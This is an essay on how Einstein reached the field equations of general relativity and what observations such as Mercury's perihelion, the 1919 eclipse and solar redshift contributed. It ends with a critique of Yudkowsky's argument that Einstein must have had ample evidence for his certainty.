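$$\sum_{\alpha\beta}\frac{\partial}{\partial x^\alpha}\left(g^{\alpha\beta}\frac{\partial g^{\mu\nu}}{\partial x^\beta}\right)+\text{further terms}=\kappa T^{\mu\nu}$$

To find the further terms he demanded conservation of energy and momentum, as he had when he repaired his theory of the variable speed of light in early 1912. Norton notes that Einstein took pains to explain the method, using electrostatics as his example. Electric charge of density $\rho$ in a potential $\varphi$ feels a force $-\rho\nabla\varphi$ on each unit of volume. Replacing $\rho$ with $\nabla^2\varphi$, by the field equation of electrostatics, turns the force into a product of derivatives of $\varphi$, and this product satisfies an identity:

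$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x_\nu}\nabla^2\varphi=\sum_\mu\frac{\partial}{\partial x_\mu}\left(\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x_\nu}\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x_\mu}\right)-\frac12\frac{\partial}{\partial x_\nu}\sum_\mu\left(\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x_\mu}\right)^2$$

Every term on the right is a derivative, so momentum that leaves one small region enters the next, and the forces on an isolated group of charges add up to zero. Einstein pointed out that someone who knew only the first term on the right could recover the rest of the identity with the product rule and then read off the field equation. He and Grossmann did the same with the components of the metric in place of $\varphi$, in a calculation that fills two journal pages.

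By August 1913 Einstein had put the result in a form that brings out its resemblance to electromagnetism. In Maxwell's theory, charges and currents determine the divergence of the field, which measures how much of it spreads out from each point. The *Entwurf* equations have the same structure:

$$\text{divergence of the gravitational field}=\kappa\,(\text{energy-momentum of matter}+\text{energy-momentum of the gravitational field})$$

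Einstein defined the gravitational field as minus the gradient of the metric, as an electrostatic field is minus the gradient of its potential. The force on matter was also field times source, as it is for electric forces.

The theory lacked general covariance, however. When it appeared in 1913, Einstein could guarantee only that the field equations kept their form under linear changes of coordinates. Such changes relate one uniformly moving observer to another, but not to an accelerated one. He cautiously called it a "generalized" rather than a "general" theory of relativity.

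### The hole argument

Within a few months Einstein had persuaded himself that limited covariance was not a defect. In August 1913 he found an argument that seemed to rule out generally covariant field equations. The argument concerns a region of spacetime without matter, which he called a hole.

1. Suppose the equations are generally covariant and that, for some arrangement of matter outside the hole, the metric $g(x)$ solves them.
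2. Introduce new coordinates $x'$ that agree with $x$ outside the hole and gradually depart from it inside. In these coordinates different functions, $g'(x')$, describe the same field.
3. The equations look the same in both coordinate systems, so the functions $g'$ solve them whatever one calls the variable. It follows that $g'(x)$, in the old coordinates, is a solution too.
4. There are now two solutions in the same coordinates and with the same matter, and they differ inside the hole.

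Einstein concluded that in such a theory matter could not determine the gravitational field.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion follows only if a coordinate label picks out the same physical point in both solutions. Suppose two rays of light cross inside the hole. With $g(x)$ they might cross at the point labelled 5, and with $g'(x)$ at the point labelled 7. In both cases they cross, and a clock at the crossing shows the same time. No measurement could distinguish the two solutions, so they describe a single physical situation.

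Historians long assumed that Einstein had mistaken one field in two coordinate systems for two fields. Janssen and Renn (Physics Today, 2015) credit John Stachel, the founding editor of Einstein's collected papers, with showing that the argument was more careful than that. Einstein didn't mention the argument in November 1915 and worked out his reply to it only later, when colleagues pressed him.

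Norton suspects that the same mistake had already misled Einstein in the notebook. Räz (2015), in *Gone Till November*, calls the explanation by coordinate restrictions the "majority view" among the historians who reconstructed the calculations, with Norton dissenting. Norton holds that Einstein understood coordinate conditions all along. If Einstein also thought that coordinate labels marked real points, he would have required more of the Newtonian limit than any generally covariant theory can satisfy.

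Norton (2005), in *What Was Einstein's "Fateful Prejudice"?*, writes that with this rejection Einstein "all but lost his last chance of deliverance". In Norton's favour, the notebook contains the coordinate condition that physicists now use to derive Newton's law from the Ricci tensor, but the formula alone doesn't show how Einstein meant it. Janssen and Renn, who side with the majority, admit that their account of 1915 fits either view.

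### The uniqueness argument of 1914

Einstein also argued that conservation of energy and momentum permitted only linear changes of coordinates. In November 1913 he told the physicist Paul Ehrenfest that the matter had been settled to his "full satisfaction", and asked what could be more beautiful than a restriction that follows from the conservation laws. Within months he found that the argument rested on a false premise.

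He replaced it in a second paper with Grossmann, early in 1914. They derived the *Entwurf* equations from a Lagrangian and found four conditions on the coordinates that guaranteed conservation. The same conditions determined which coordinate systems the equations held in. Einstein convinced himself that these systems included enough accelerated and rotating ones to make all motion relative. He told Besso in March that the mathematical theory of covariance had been "only an impediment" and that the direct, physical route had proved the only feasible one.

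That October, now in Berlin, he finished a long review article with the words "general theory of relativity" in its title, in which he tried to prove that no other field equations were possible. He left the Lagrangian open at first, required conservation of energy and momentum, and derived further conditions that he believed only the *Entwurf* Lagrangian met. He wrote that he had arrived at definite field equations "in a completely formal manner", without direct use of physical knowledge about gravity.

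Janssen and Renn show that both claims were wrong. Einstein had modelled the Lagrangian on Maxwell's and assumed, following Newton's theory, that it contains only first derivatives. He had derived the supposedly decisive conditions from the conservation of energy and momentum. Every Lagrangian that keeps its value under linear changes of coordinates satisfies those conditions, so they could not be used to choose between such Lagrangians.

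Readers could have caught the error. The physicist Max Abraham complained to the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita that Einstein's choice of Lagrangian was arbitrary. Levi-Civita studied the article and disputed other parts of it in letters to Einstein in the spring of 1915. Einstein did not concede, and neither man raised the uniqueness argument.

### September and October 1915

Besso had spotted a different problem in August 1913, when he warned Einstein that the metric in rotating coordinates does not solve the *Entwurf* equations. According to Renn and colleagues, Einstein accepted this for a while, but early in 1914 he decided on general grounds that the metric had to be a solution, and he did not listen when Besso questioned this. In September 1915 he repeated the calculation and found that the metric was not a solution. On 30 September he wrote to the astronomer Freundlich of "a blatant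 contradiction" and asked for help, since he doubted he would find the mistake himself: "my mind is too set in a deep rut".

On 12 October Einstein explained to Lorentz why the uniqueness argument was empty, but he did not abandon the theory. In the same letter he maintained that the *Entwurf* equations were the only ones that gave Newton's law for weak, unchanging fields. He had also known since 1913 that they gave the wrong figure for Mercury. Renn argues that all these failures affected only Einstein's more ambitious hopes for the theory. The equations still conserved energy and momentum and agreed with Newton, as Einstein had designed them to do.

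Einstein was more confident in the *Entwurf* theory than his evidence justified. He had not checked several of the arguments for it closely enough, and he had set aside a friend's correct calculation because it conflicted with a general conviction. But he found both errors himself, without new observations.

The collapse of the uniqueness argument also gave him room to move. If conservation did not fix the Lagrangian, he could change the Lagrangian and keep the rest of the mathematical apparatus he had built in 1914. Janssen and Renn think that he kept the Lagrangian's form, which is roughly the square of the gravitational field, and changed what he meant by the field. Apart from an overall sign, the old definition had a single derivative of the metric,

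$$\tfrac12\sum_\rho g^{\alpha\rho}\,\frac{\partial g_{\rho\mu}}{\partial x^\nu},$$

and the new one has three:

$$\tfrac12\sum_\rho g^{\alpha\rho}\left(\frac{\partial g_{\rho\mu}}{\partial x^\nu}+\frac{\partial g_{\rho\nu}}{\partial x^\mu}-\frac{\partial g_{\mu\nu}}{\partial x^\rho}\right)$$

Mathematicians knew the second expression as a Christoffel symbol. It appears in the equation for the path of a freely falling body, which makes it a natural choice for the gravitational field. Putting it into the old Lagrangian and allowing only volume-preserving changes of coordinates gives field equations that contain exactly the November tensor, so Einstein had returned to the equations he had rejected in the notebook.

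### Four papers in November

He submitted the first paper to the Prussian Academy on 4 November, 23 days after his letter to Lorentz. The new field equations were

$$N_{\mu\nu}=\kappa T_{\mu\nu}.$$

Einstein recovered Newton's law by using the formula that had caused the trouble in 1912, this time as a coordinate condition. He then pointed out that the equations also allow rotating coordinates.

One remaining oddity was that conservation of energy and momentum now allowed the determinant $g$ to be constant only where $T$ was zero. $T$, which also appears in Nordström's equation, is the trace of the energy-momentum tensor, and for ordinary matter it is close to the density of mass. So wherever there was ordinary matter, Einstein couldn't use coordinates with $g=-1$, although these were the most natural ones for his equations.

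A week later he removed the obstacle by assuming that $T$ is zero everywhere. It is zero for electromagnetic fields, and some physicists hoped to show that all matter consists of such fields. In coordinates with $g=-1$ the Ricci tensor reduces to the November tensor, so Einstein could now read the equations of 4 November as a special case of

$$R_{\mu\nu}=\kappa T_{\mu\nu},\qquad T=0.$$

These were generally covariant at last, but they depended on a speculative theory of matter.

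In the third paper, on 18 November, Einstein applied the equations to Mercury and noticed that space around the Sun is not flat, even in the first approximation. Norton quotes a letter in which Einstein told Besso that Besso would be surprised by this. The discovery removed Einstein's main reason for rejecting the final equations in 1912.

The fourth paper, on 25 November, gave the equations their final form:

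$$R_{\mu\nu}=\kappa\left(T_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac12\,g_{\mu\nu}T\right)$$

With the added trace term, Einstein could use coordinates with $g=-1$ whatever the value of $T$, so he no longer needed the hypothesis about matter. For example, the energy-momentum tensor of matter at rest with density $\rho$ has only one nonzero component, $T_{00}=\rho$ in units where $c=1$, so $T=\rho$ too. Without the trace term, this matter would act only on the time component of the metric. With it, the right-hand side is $\tfrac12\kappa\rho$ for the time component and each of the three diagonal space components, so matter curves space as well as slowing clocks.

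The trace term also settles the question of conservation. Multiplying the equation by the inverse metric and summing gives $R=-\kappa T$. Using this to replace $T$ on the right yields the form in which Lovelock's theorem was later stated:

$$R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac12\,g_{\mu\nu}R=\kappa T_{\mu\nu}$$

Because the left side has zero divergence, conservation of energy and momentum follows from the equations. In 1915 Einstein argued instead that, with the new term, the energy-momentum of matter enters the equations in the same way as that of the gravitational field. The Mercury calculation still held after the change, because both $T_{\mu\nu}$ and $T$ are zero in the empty space around the Sun, so the equations of 11 and 25 November are the same there.

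### Hilbert's parallel attempt

Einstein was in a hurry in November 1915 because David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, was working on the same problem. Hilbert had started after inviting Einstein to Göttingen that summer to lecture on the *Entwurf* theory. The two exchanged letters during November, each trying to find out how far the other had got. Hilbert presented his field equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein's fourth paper. Einstein complained to his friend Heinrich Zangger that the one colleague who had really understood the theory was trying to "nostrify" it, or make it his own. He and Hilbert soon made peace.

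Hilbert's paper did not appear in print until March 1916, and he revised it substantially after the page proofs, a set of which the historian Leo Corry found in Göttingen in the 1990s. For decades it had looked as if Hilbert had beaten Einstein to the field equations by pure mathematics. As late as 1994 the physicist Kip Thorne wrote that Hilbert had found the law "by an elegant, succinct mathematical route" while Einstein made one mistake after another.

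In the proofs, Hilbert correctly takes the curvature scalar $R$ as the gravitational part of his Lagrangian. He also accepts Einstein's hole argument, and to get around it he adds a restriction on the coordinates, which he calls the energy theorem. As a result, the theory as a whole is not generally covariant. Janssen and Renn wrote in *Physics Today* that this theory was in important ways closer to the *Entwurf* theory than to general relativity.

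Renn goes further and says that Hilbert's key insight came only after he had seen Einstein's publication. Norton is more generous. In his view, the proofs do not state the field equations in a form comparable to Einstein's, but they contain the recipe for them, and following it would have taken no special brilliance. Renn and Norton are partly judging different things. Hilbert had a correct starting point for the gravitational side of the equations, but he did not yet have the theory, because he still thought that only some coordinate systems were admissible. He also owed his starting point partly to Einstein, who had already established that the metric represents gravity.

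### Whether mathematics or physics led

In the first November paper, Einstein wrote that he had lost trust in the *Entwurf* equations, looked for a natural way to limit the possibilities, and so returned to general covariance. He wrote to Sommerfeld at the end of the month that a satisfactory solution could come only from Riemann's mathematics. In December he wrote to Besso, "This time the most obvious was correct".

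Norton takes Einstein at his word and points out how great a reversal this was. In 1912 the elegant formulas of Max Abraham's theory of gravity had impressed Einstein for two weeks, but he then ridiculed the theory with the comment "This is what happens when one operates formally, without thinking physically!" Norton thinks Einstein lost almost three years, and nearly lost the equations to Hilbert, because he chose physics over mathematics in 1913, and that he finished within a month once he used the mathematics as his guide. Norton traces Einstein's later faith in mathematical simplicity to this experience.

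Janssen and Renn give more weight to other remarks from the same weeks. In the first November paper Einstein called his old definition of the gravitational field "a fateful prejudice", and he told Sommerfeld that the new one had been "the key to [the] solution". These remarks make little sense if he had simply gone back to Riemann's tensor, but they do if he was adjusting the *Entwurf* Lagrangian. The odd condition on the determinant in the first paper also looks like a leftover from the 1914 formalism. On Janssen and Renn's account, Einstein used that formalism to reach the new equations, but he presented the mathematical route because it was shorter and more convincing, and because the physical one would have reminded readers of the failed proof of 1914. They think he later forgot that he had taken the physical route.

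They call their case "strong but largely circumstantial", and concede that no document shows whether Einstein first redefined the field or first returned to the Riemann tensor. Their argument is supported by Einstein's unreliable accounts of his own methods, in which he credited whichever method seemed to have just worked. In 1914 he described the derivation of the wrong equations as completely formal, although it was full of physics. In March of that year he told Besso that the mathematics had been an obstacle, but in December 1915 he told him that the physics had been.

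Norton has since come to agree with them in part. In 2020 he still saw no reason to doubt that covariance was Einstein's main concern, but he agreed that Einstein could return to it in November 1915 because the *Entwurf* formalism already secured conservation of energy and momentum.

The equations are also evidence against the view that Einstein found them by mathematics alone. The simplest generally covariant candidate is $R_{\mu\nu}=\kappa T_{\mu\nu}$, which he published on 11 November and which is wrong for ordinary matter. He needed the trace term to correct it, and his argument for that term came from energy and momentum. It is also not obvious that he should have trusted mathematics more in 1912, since he believed then that the mathematical candidates contradicted Newton's law or could not accommodate rotation. The physical strategy failed too, because it led to the *Entwurf* equations,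 which satisfied both conservation and the Newtonian limit but proved inadequate when judged by their covariance.

Janssen and Renn think that Einstein needed both the physical and the mathematical route in November 1915, and that their agreement made him confident he was right. He had been just as confident in October 1914, when he also believed that physics and mathematics led to the same equations. This time the agreement was genuine, since the new Lagrangian and the Riemann tensor both lead to the November tensor. But Einstein still had to correct the equations based on that tensor twice that month.

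## What observations contributed before and after November 1915

Einstein used hardly any new measurements to find the field equations, but he knew of three astronomical effects that could support or contradict his theory. An irregularity in Mercury's orbit had puzzled astronomers since 1859. Nobody had yet managed to check whether the Sun bends starlight, and measurements of the redshift of sunlight were contradictory.

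### Mercury's missing 43 seconds

In Newton's theory, a planet alone with the Sun would keep tracing the same ellipse, and its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, would not move. The pull of the other planets makes Mercury's perihelion advance by about 530 seconds of arc (530″) per century, where 1″ is 1/3,600 of a degree. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that it advances faster than that. By 1915 astronomers put the unexplained excess at 45″ ± 5″ per century, enough to turn the ellipse once around in about three million years.

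In general relativity, the perihelion advances even when no other planet is present. The angle per orbit, in radians, is

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the Sun, $a$ is half the length of the ellipse and $e$ is its eccentricity, which measures how far it departs from a circle. For Mercury:

- $GM/c^2$ is 1.477 kilometres.
- $a(1-e^2)$ is 57.91 million kilometres × (1 − 0.2056²), or 55.46 million kilometres.
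- $\Delta\varphi$ is therefore 6π × 1.477 / 55,460,000 = 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035″ per orbit.
- Mercury completes 415.2 orbits in a century, so the total is 43.0″.

Einstein derived this from an equation for the shape of the orbit. With $x=1/r$ for the inverse of the distance from the Sun, and in units where $c=1$, it reads

$$\left(\frac{dx}{d\varphi}\right)^2=\frac{2A}{B^2}+\frac{\alpha}{B^2}\,x-x^2+\alpha x^3.$$

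The constants $A$ and $B$ depend on the planet's energy and angular momentum, and $\alpha$ is $2GM$. Newton's equation is the same without the last term. That term acts like a slight extra attraction close to the Sun, so the planet travels a little more than half a turn between its nearest and farthest points. Einstein could not adjust anything here to fit Mercury's motion, because the Newtonian limit had already fixed $\alpha$.

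### The calculation of 1913

Einstein was interested in Mercury from the start. *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, by the editors of his papers, traces this interest to a letter of 1907. When Besso visited him in Zurich in June 1913, they worked out what the *Entwurf* theory predicted for the motion of Mercury's perihelion. About fifty pages of their notes survive, and Janssen and Renn (2021) reconstruct the main steps in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*.

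Einstein calculated the Sun's field by successive approximations. Besso then derived an equation for the angle between a planet's nearest and farthest points, and Einstein integrated it. His approximations were so crude that the advance disappeared altogether. Besso repeated the last steps with more care and found an advance equivalent to

$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{5\pi}{2}\,\frac{GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

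per orbit. This is 5/12 of the value in general relativity, or about 18″ per century.

When Einstein first put in the numbers, he got 1,821″, more than three times the combined effect of all the other planets, and wrote "independently checked" beside it. He had used a solar mass ten times too large, in a version of the formula that squares the mass. Besso seems to have found the mistake first. The two also looked for other effects that might supply the remaining 25″ or so. The Sun's rotation contributed far too little, and in the wrong direction.

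Einstein kept the theory and published nothing about Mercury. Early in 1914 he sent Besso the notes and urged him to finish the work, but in December Johannes Droste, a student of Lorentz, published the figure of 18″, which de Sitter had calculated independently.

Janssen and Renn think Einstein was "perfectly rational" to keep his theory after one of its predictions failed, although the philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should give up a theory in that situation. A prediction of 1,800″ would have refuted the theory, but 18″ left part of the problem unsolved, and unseen matter near the Sun could have accounted for the rest. They add that if missing the number by more than half mattered little, getting it exactly right seems less important too. That does not quite follow, because a shortfall can have many causes and so is weak evidence against a theory, while an exact match is harder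 to get by accident when the theory has no constant to adjust.

### A week before the final equations

Einstein gave three reasons for abandoning the *Entwurf* equations in a letter of 28 November 1915 (*To Arnold Sommerfeld*, Einstein Papers Project). The equations failed for rotation, they gave 18″ for Mercury instead of 45″, and his argument for their uniqueness was empty. He had known the Mercury figure for more than two years, so it can hardly have been enough by itself to make him abandon the theory. He seems to have considered it a serious failure only after the theoretical arguments had broken down.

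Einstein presented the new result to the Prussian Academy on 18 November. The equations of 11 November gave an advance of 43″ per century for Mercury's perihelion, and he reported complete agreement with observation. The final equations, a week later, left the figure unchanged. In January 1916 he explained to Besso that the effect was so much larger than in their joint calculation because, in the new theory, the curvature of space near the Sun contributes to the perihelion's motion.

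Hilbert congratulated Einstein the next day and marvelled at how fast he could calculate. Einstein did not tell Hilbert that he had practised on the same problem in 1913, and his paper did not mention Besso. He later told Fokker that the result had given him heart palpitations. In December he wrote to Sommerfeld that he had learned to value "the pedantic precision of astronomy", which he used to mock in private.

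When Einstein wrote down the final equations, he already had one precise success, Mercury's perihelion advance, so his confidence before the eclipse of 1919 did not rest on principles alone. The other planets added little. Astronomers had reported unexplained advances of 11″ for the Earth and 9″ for Mars, where his formula gives 4″ and 1″. Einstein argued that these figures deserved little weight because the perihelion of an almost circular orbit is hard to locate. The quantity astronomers can measure well is the advance multiplied by the eccentricity. The astronomer Simon Newcomb had put its unexplained part at 8.48″ ± 0.43″ for Mercury but only 0.75″ ± 0.35″ for Mars, so Einstein could reasonably rely on Mercury alone.

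Einstein's theory was not the only one that could account for Mercury's orbit, however. In 1898 the German schoolteacher Paul Gerber had published the same formula, derived from an assumption about the speed of gravity. Physicists found his derivation faulty, but opponents of relativity had it reprinted in 1917 to dispute Einstein's achievement. A prediction of something nobody had yet measured would be harder to dismiss this way.

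### Two predictions for starlight

Einstein made such a prediction in 1911, four years before he had the right theory. He reasoned from the equivalence principle that clocks run slower near the Sun and that light therefore appears to travel more slowly there. The side of a light wave nearer the Sun lags behind, and the wave turns towards the Sun, much as light bends when it enters glass. A ray that grazes the Sun, whose radius $R$ is 696,000 kilometres, turns through

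$$\delta_{1911}=\frac{2GM}{c^2R}=0.87''.$$

Newton's theory gives the same angle if one treats light as a stream of particles that fall like anything else. The *Entwurf* theory gives it too, because space around the Sun stays flat in that theory to a first approximation. In November 1915 Einstein found that the curvature of space bends the light by an equal amount again:

$$\delta_{1915}=\frac{4GM}{c^2R}=1.75''.$$

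He announced the new value in the Mercury paper, where he rounded it to 1.7″ and gave his earlier one as 0.85″.

Stars near the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so astronomers photograph them then and compare their positions with those in photographs taken at night, when the Sun is in another part of the sky. Freundlich first searched plates from past eclipses, but they were unsuitable. Charles Perrine, who directed the Argentine national observatory, led an expedition to Brazil in October 1912, but rain prevented observations. In August 1914 Freundlich went to the Crimea. According to Astronomy's *Aug. 21, 1914* (2026), the outbreak of war led to the arrest of his whole party and the seizure of their equipment.

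The physicist Lawrence Krauss points out in *The Errors of Albert* (Scientific American, 2015) that Einstein was lucky these attempts failed. A good measurement in 1914 would have shown about twice the bending Einstein was then predicting, and Krauss thinks people might have been less willing to accept general relativity afterwards. But the measurement would also have ruled out Nordström's theory, which predicts no bending. It might even have helped Einstein by making him question the assumption that space near the Sun is flat.

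Einstein had wanted the eclipse to settle the choice between his theory and Nordström's. In a letter of August 1913, quoted by Hentschel, he told Freundlich that Nordström's theory was very reasonable and that only the astronomers could decide: "Nothing can be done here through theoretical means."

### The eclipse of 29 May 1919

The next serious attempt came in June 1918, when a team from the Lick Observatory photographed an eclipse at Goldendale, in Washington State. The team's preliminary result seemed to contradict Einstein's prediction, but the observatory never published it formally.

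The eclipse of May 1919 offered much better conditions, because the Sun stood in front of the Hyades, a cluster with many bright stars. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised two British expeditions. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson went to Sobral in northern Brazil, while Eddington and Edwin Cottingham went to the island of Principe off West Africa. Both parties had an astrographic telescope, a type designed for mapping the sky, and the Sobral party also had a smaller one with a 4-inch lens. On an astrographic plate, a shift of 1.75″ in a star's position is about three hundredths of a millimetre.

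The astronomers had three predictions to compare: no bending, 0.87″ and 1.75″. Thick cloud at Principe left Eddington with only two satisfactory plates, whereas the sky at Sobral was mostly clear, according to *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020).

| Telescope | Useful plates | Bending at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98″ ± 0.12″ |
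| Principe, astrographic | 2 | 1.61″ ± 0.30″ |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93″, from blurred images |

The margins are probable errors, so the true value has an even chance of lying within them. If the errors were purely random, the Principe plates would provide about two bits of evidence for the full bending over the half, and the 4-inch plates about 27. The figure of 27 is too high because it ignores systematic errors such as the one that spoiled the remaining plates. But it shows that the case for Einstein depended mainly on Sobral, although Eddington became far more famous.

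The dispute concerns the astrographic plates from Sobral, which Dyson left out of the final result. In *Relativity and Eclipses* (1980), Earman and Glymour argued that the British measurements conflicted and supported Einstein only if one ignored many of them. Later critics accused Eddington, who admired the theory, of discarding evidence against it.

The astronomers had a reason to distrust the plates from the astrographic telescope at Sobral. Gravity shifts a star's image away from the Sun, and the shift is largest for the stars closest to it. A change in the photograph's scale, for example when the telescope goes out of focus, also moves the images outward, but it moves the stars farthest from the Sun most. Astronomers can separate the two effects if they have sharp images of stars at several distances from the Sun. At Sobral, the Sun's heat had distorted the mirror that fed light into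 the telescope, which blurred the images.

Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, shows how much the measured deflection depended on the scale of the plates. Dyson and his colleagues could not tell whether the heat had changed the scale or only blurred the images. They got 0.93″ when they calculated the scale from the eclipse plates themselves, but 1.52″, much closer to the results from the other two telescopes, when they assumed it was the same as on the comparison plates that the Sobral party took in July. Anyone determined to support Einstein could have reported 1.52″ and kept all the plates.

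According to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019), it was Dyson, in consultation with Davidson, who decided to leave out the Sobral astrographic plates, so the accusation against Eddington is also misdirected. Dyson did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory. In 1979 G. M. Harvey published a new analysis of the Sobral plates, using a modern measuring machine. The 4-inch plates gave a deflection of 1.90″ ± 0.11″ and the astrographic plates gave 1.55″ ± 0.34″. The decision to leave out the astrographic plates thus looks sound, though it required judgement, and the astronomers knew which answer each choice would favour.

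### Redshifts that would not appear

For several years, observations gave less support to Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity lowers the frequency of its light. The expected drop is what we would see if the Sun were receding from us at about 600 metres per second. Gas at the Sun's surface rises and sinks at comparable speeds, producing its own Doppler shifts, and astronomers suspected that pressure also shifted the spectral lines.

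In 1911 Einstein cited measurements by the French physicists Charles Fabry and Henri Buisson as a possible sign of gravitational redshift, though Fabry and Buisson had attributed the shifts they measured to pressure. Karl Schwarzschild in Germany, John Evershed in India and Charles St. John in California then looked for the redshift in the solar spectrum and got contradictory results. St. John reported in 1917 that he had not found it. Hentschel calls the situation in 1920 "rather devastating", and some theorists began to ask whether general relativity could be retained if there were no redshift.

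Freundlich claimed in 1915 to have seen gravitational redshift in the light of stars other than the Sun. Einstein mentioned this in his Mercury paper and told Sommerfeld that the theory seemed secure enough to him, partly because of Freundlich's claim, although it was controversial. Editors at the Einstein Papers Project note that Einstein had become more cautious about it by December.

A missing redshift would have been worse for Einstein than a missing deflection, because it would have counted against the equivalence principle, but finding the redshift would not have favored his theory over Nordström's. St. John, who had doubted the redshift, accepted it in 1923, but no experiment confirmed it precisely until Pound and Rebka's in 1960. In 2003 physicists used radio signals to and from the Cassini spacecraft to confirm, to about two parts in 100,000, the curvature of space near the Sun that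 general relativity predicts.

### Certainty before the eclipse

Einstein's best-known written statement of confidence dates from about 10 March 1914, when he told Besso that he was now sure his theory was right, "whether the observation of the solar eclipse succeeds or not" (translation from AIP's *Einstein's portrait*). Holton reads this as indifference to the result. But Hentschel's translation also has "succeed", which could refer to whether the observation could be made at all, since rain had ruined Perrine's in 1912. The letter proves that Einstein was sure in advance, but not that he would have ignored a clear measurement against him.

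In another letter from the same days, Einstein told Zangger that he no longer had "the slightest doubt" about the theory, because he had proved that its equations held for observers in any kind of motion. He wrote that nature shows us only the lion's tail, but that he was certain the rest of the lion was attached to it.

The proof was wrong, and so was the theory. Seven months earlier, Einstein had told Freundlich that theoretical reasoning could not decide between his theory and Nordström's. No observation had supported his theory since, and he knew that its figure for Mercury was 25″ too low, yet an invalid argument had made him nearly certain. This makes it harder to treat his certainty in 1919 as a sign of good judgement, because in 1914 he had felt just as certain about equations he later called untenable. His position in 1919 was better in one respect, since his theory then gave the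 correct figure for Mercury.

### What he said would refute him

Einstein said both publicly and privately that a single failed prediction would be enough to reject general relativity. In *The Times* of 28 November 1919, he wrote that if any conclusion drawn from the theory proved untenable, "it must be given up", since nobody could modify it without destroying the whole. He said the same about the redshift in his popular book *Relativity* (Einstein 1920), when several astronomers had failed to find it. In a December 1919 letter to Eddington, he wrote that if someone proved that the redshift did not exist, "the whole theory would have to be abandoned."

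Einstein had held a similar view from the beginning. In September 1911 he told Freundlich that if starlight did not bend, the assumptions of his theory were wrong, and he called those assumptions quite daring. Hentschel thinks Einstein held this view because he saw a theory as a tightly connected whole, in which changing one part would spoil the rest.

These statements are consistent with his confidence, since a person can be sure that a theory is right and still agree that one failed prediction would refute it. They are harder to reconcile with his remark in the windowsill story, unless he meant that he would have doubted the measurement before the theory.

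In the 1920s the American physicist Dayton Miller reported signs of an ether wind, which would make the speed of light depend on its direction and so contradict relativity. Einstein wrote in a Berlin newspaper in January 1926 that relativity could not be maintained if Miller's results were confirmed, but he advised readers to bet against them. He argued that the results were irregular and required the speed of light to depend strongly on altitude. A different experiment at high altitude had also found no such wind. Einstein suspected that small temperature differences in the apparatus had caused Miller's results. In 1955 a team led by Robert Shankland concluded that temperature was the most likely cause.

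Einstein accepted that observation could refute him, but he demanded a lot before he would call a result established. He did not treat St. John's failure to find the redshift as a refutation, and he had not treated the *Entwurf* theory's 18″ for Mercury as one either. He judged well with Miller and St. John, whose measurements were at fault, but he was too patient with the *Entwurf* theory, which was wrong.

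Einstein also became less willing to let measurements decide whether his theory was right. Freundlich observed the eclipse of 1929 and found that starlight bent by well over the predicted 1.75″, and in 1952 the physicist Max Born wrote to Einstein about Freundlich's attempts to explain the excess. Einstein replied that it did not affect him at all. He wrote that even if there were no bending, no perihelion advance and no redshift, the equations would still be convincing because they avoided the inertial system, the privileged state of unaccelerated motion that influences everything but cannot itself be influenced.

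## The argument that finding the right theory takes enough evidence to believe it

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky defends Einstein's certainty by reasoning from the number of other theories Einstein could have chosen. He does not examine what Einstein knew about gravity.

### From a count of theories to confidence

The argument has four steps.

1. Picking the right theory out of many takes evidence. If there are 100 million candidates, all equally probable at first, it takes about 27 bits to raise the right one above 50 per cent. A test that a wrong theory passes only once in a million times provides about 20 bits, and roughly a hundred wrong theories would still pass it.
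2. Hunches obey the same limit. A hunch is a process in a brain, and a brain with only 19 bits of relevant evidence cannot pick one target out of a million, which takes 20, whether the search is conscious or not.
3. It would be a strange coincidence if someone had just enough evidence to notice the right theory and no more. If general relativity took 29.3 bits to find, Einstein's reading in physics is unlikely to have supplied exactly 29.5.
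4. So Einstein probably had much more evidence than he needed. Human brains also waste much of the information they receive, so the facts in front of him probably supported the theory even more strongly than he could tell.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the evidence must come before the hunch. This reverses the usual picture, in which a scientist has a hunch and then collects evidence to convince other people.

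The third step seems plausible because certainty costs so little extra. By Yudkowsky's count, 27 bits make the right theory slightly more likely than not, and 34 bits make it more than 99 per cent probable. If $s$ is the number of bits beyond those needed for even odds, the probability of the theory is

$$P=\frac{2^s}{1+2^s}.$$

| Surplus in bits | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 to 1 | 53.5% |
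| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

In the second step, bits count as evidence only if they would have come out differently in a world with different laws. A commenter on the essay objected that anyone can reach a theory by flipping coins. Twenty-seven flips do pick out one item from a list of 134 million, but the coins would land the same way whichever theory was true, so they would almost always pick a wrong one.

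### How much evidence a discoverer is likely to have

The third step depends on how much the evidence varies from one theorist to another. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds if the amount is spread evenly, from ten bits less than even odds require to ten bits more, and each theorist backs the best candidate he can find. By the formula above, half of the theorists will then be right. Of those, two thirds will have had enough evidence for a confidence above 90 per cent, and only a tenth will have backed a theory that was more likely wrong than right on the evidence they had.

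The argument fails if theorists rarely have much more evidence than they need. If their evidence ranges from ten bits too few to two bits too many, none of them has grounds for more than 80 per cent confidence. Of those who turn out to be right, 43 per cent will have backed a theory that was more likely wrong than right on the evidence they had.

The surplus of evidence should usually be small where evidence arrives slowly and theorists hurry to publish before their rivals, and large where the evidence has been available for years and the mathematics is the obstacle. General relativity looks like the second case. The equal acceleration of falling bodies, the planetary orbits and the conservation of energy were all well known by 1912, and Einstein spent the next three years mostly on calculation.

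Einstein wrote down the equations in approximate form in 1912 and rejected them, though he already had nearly all the evidence he would have in 1915. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who writes of the moment when the equations "popped into" Einstein's head. A theorist can therefore give a theory his full attention, and have strong evidence for it, while considering it refuted.

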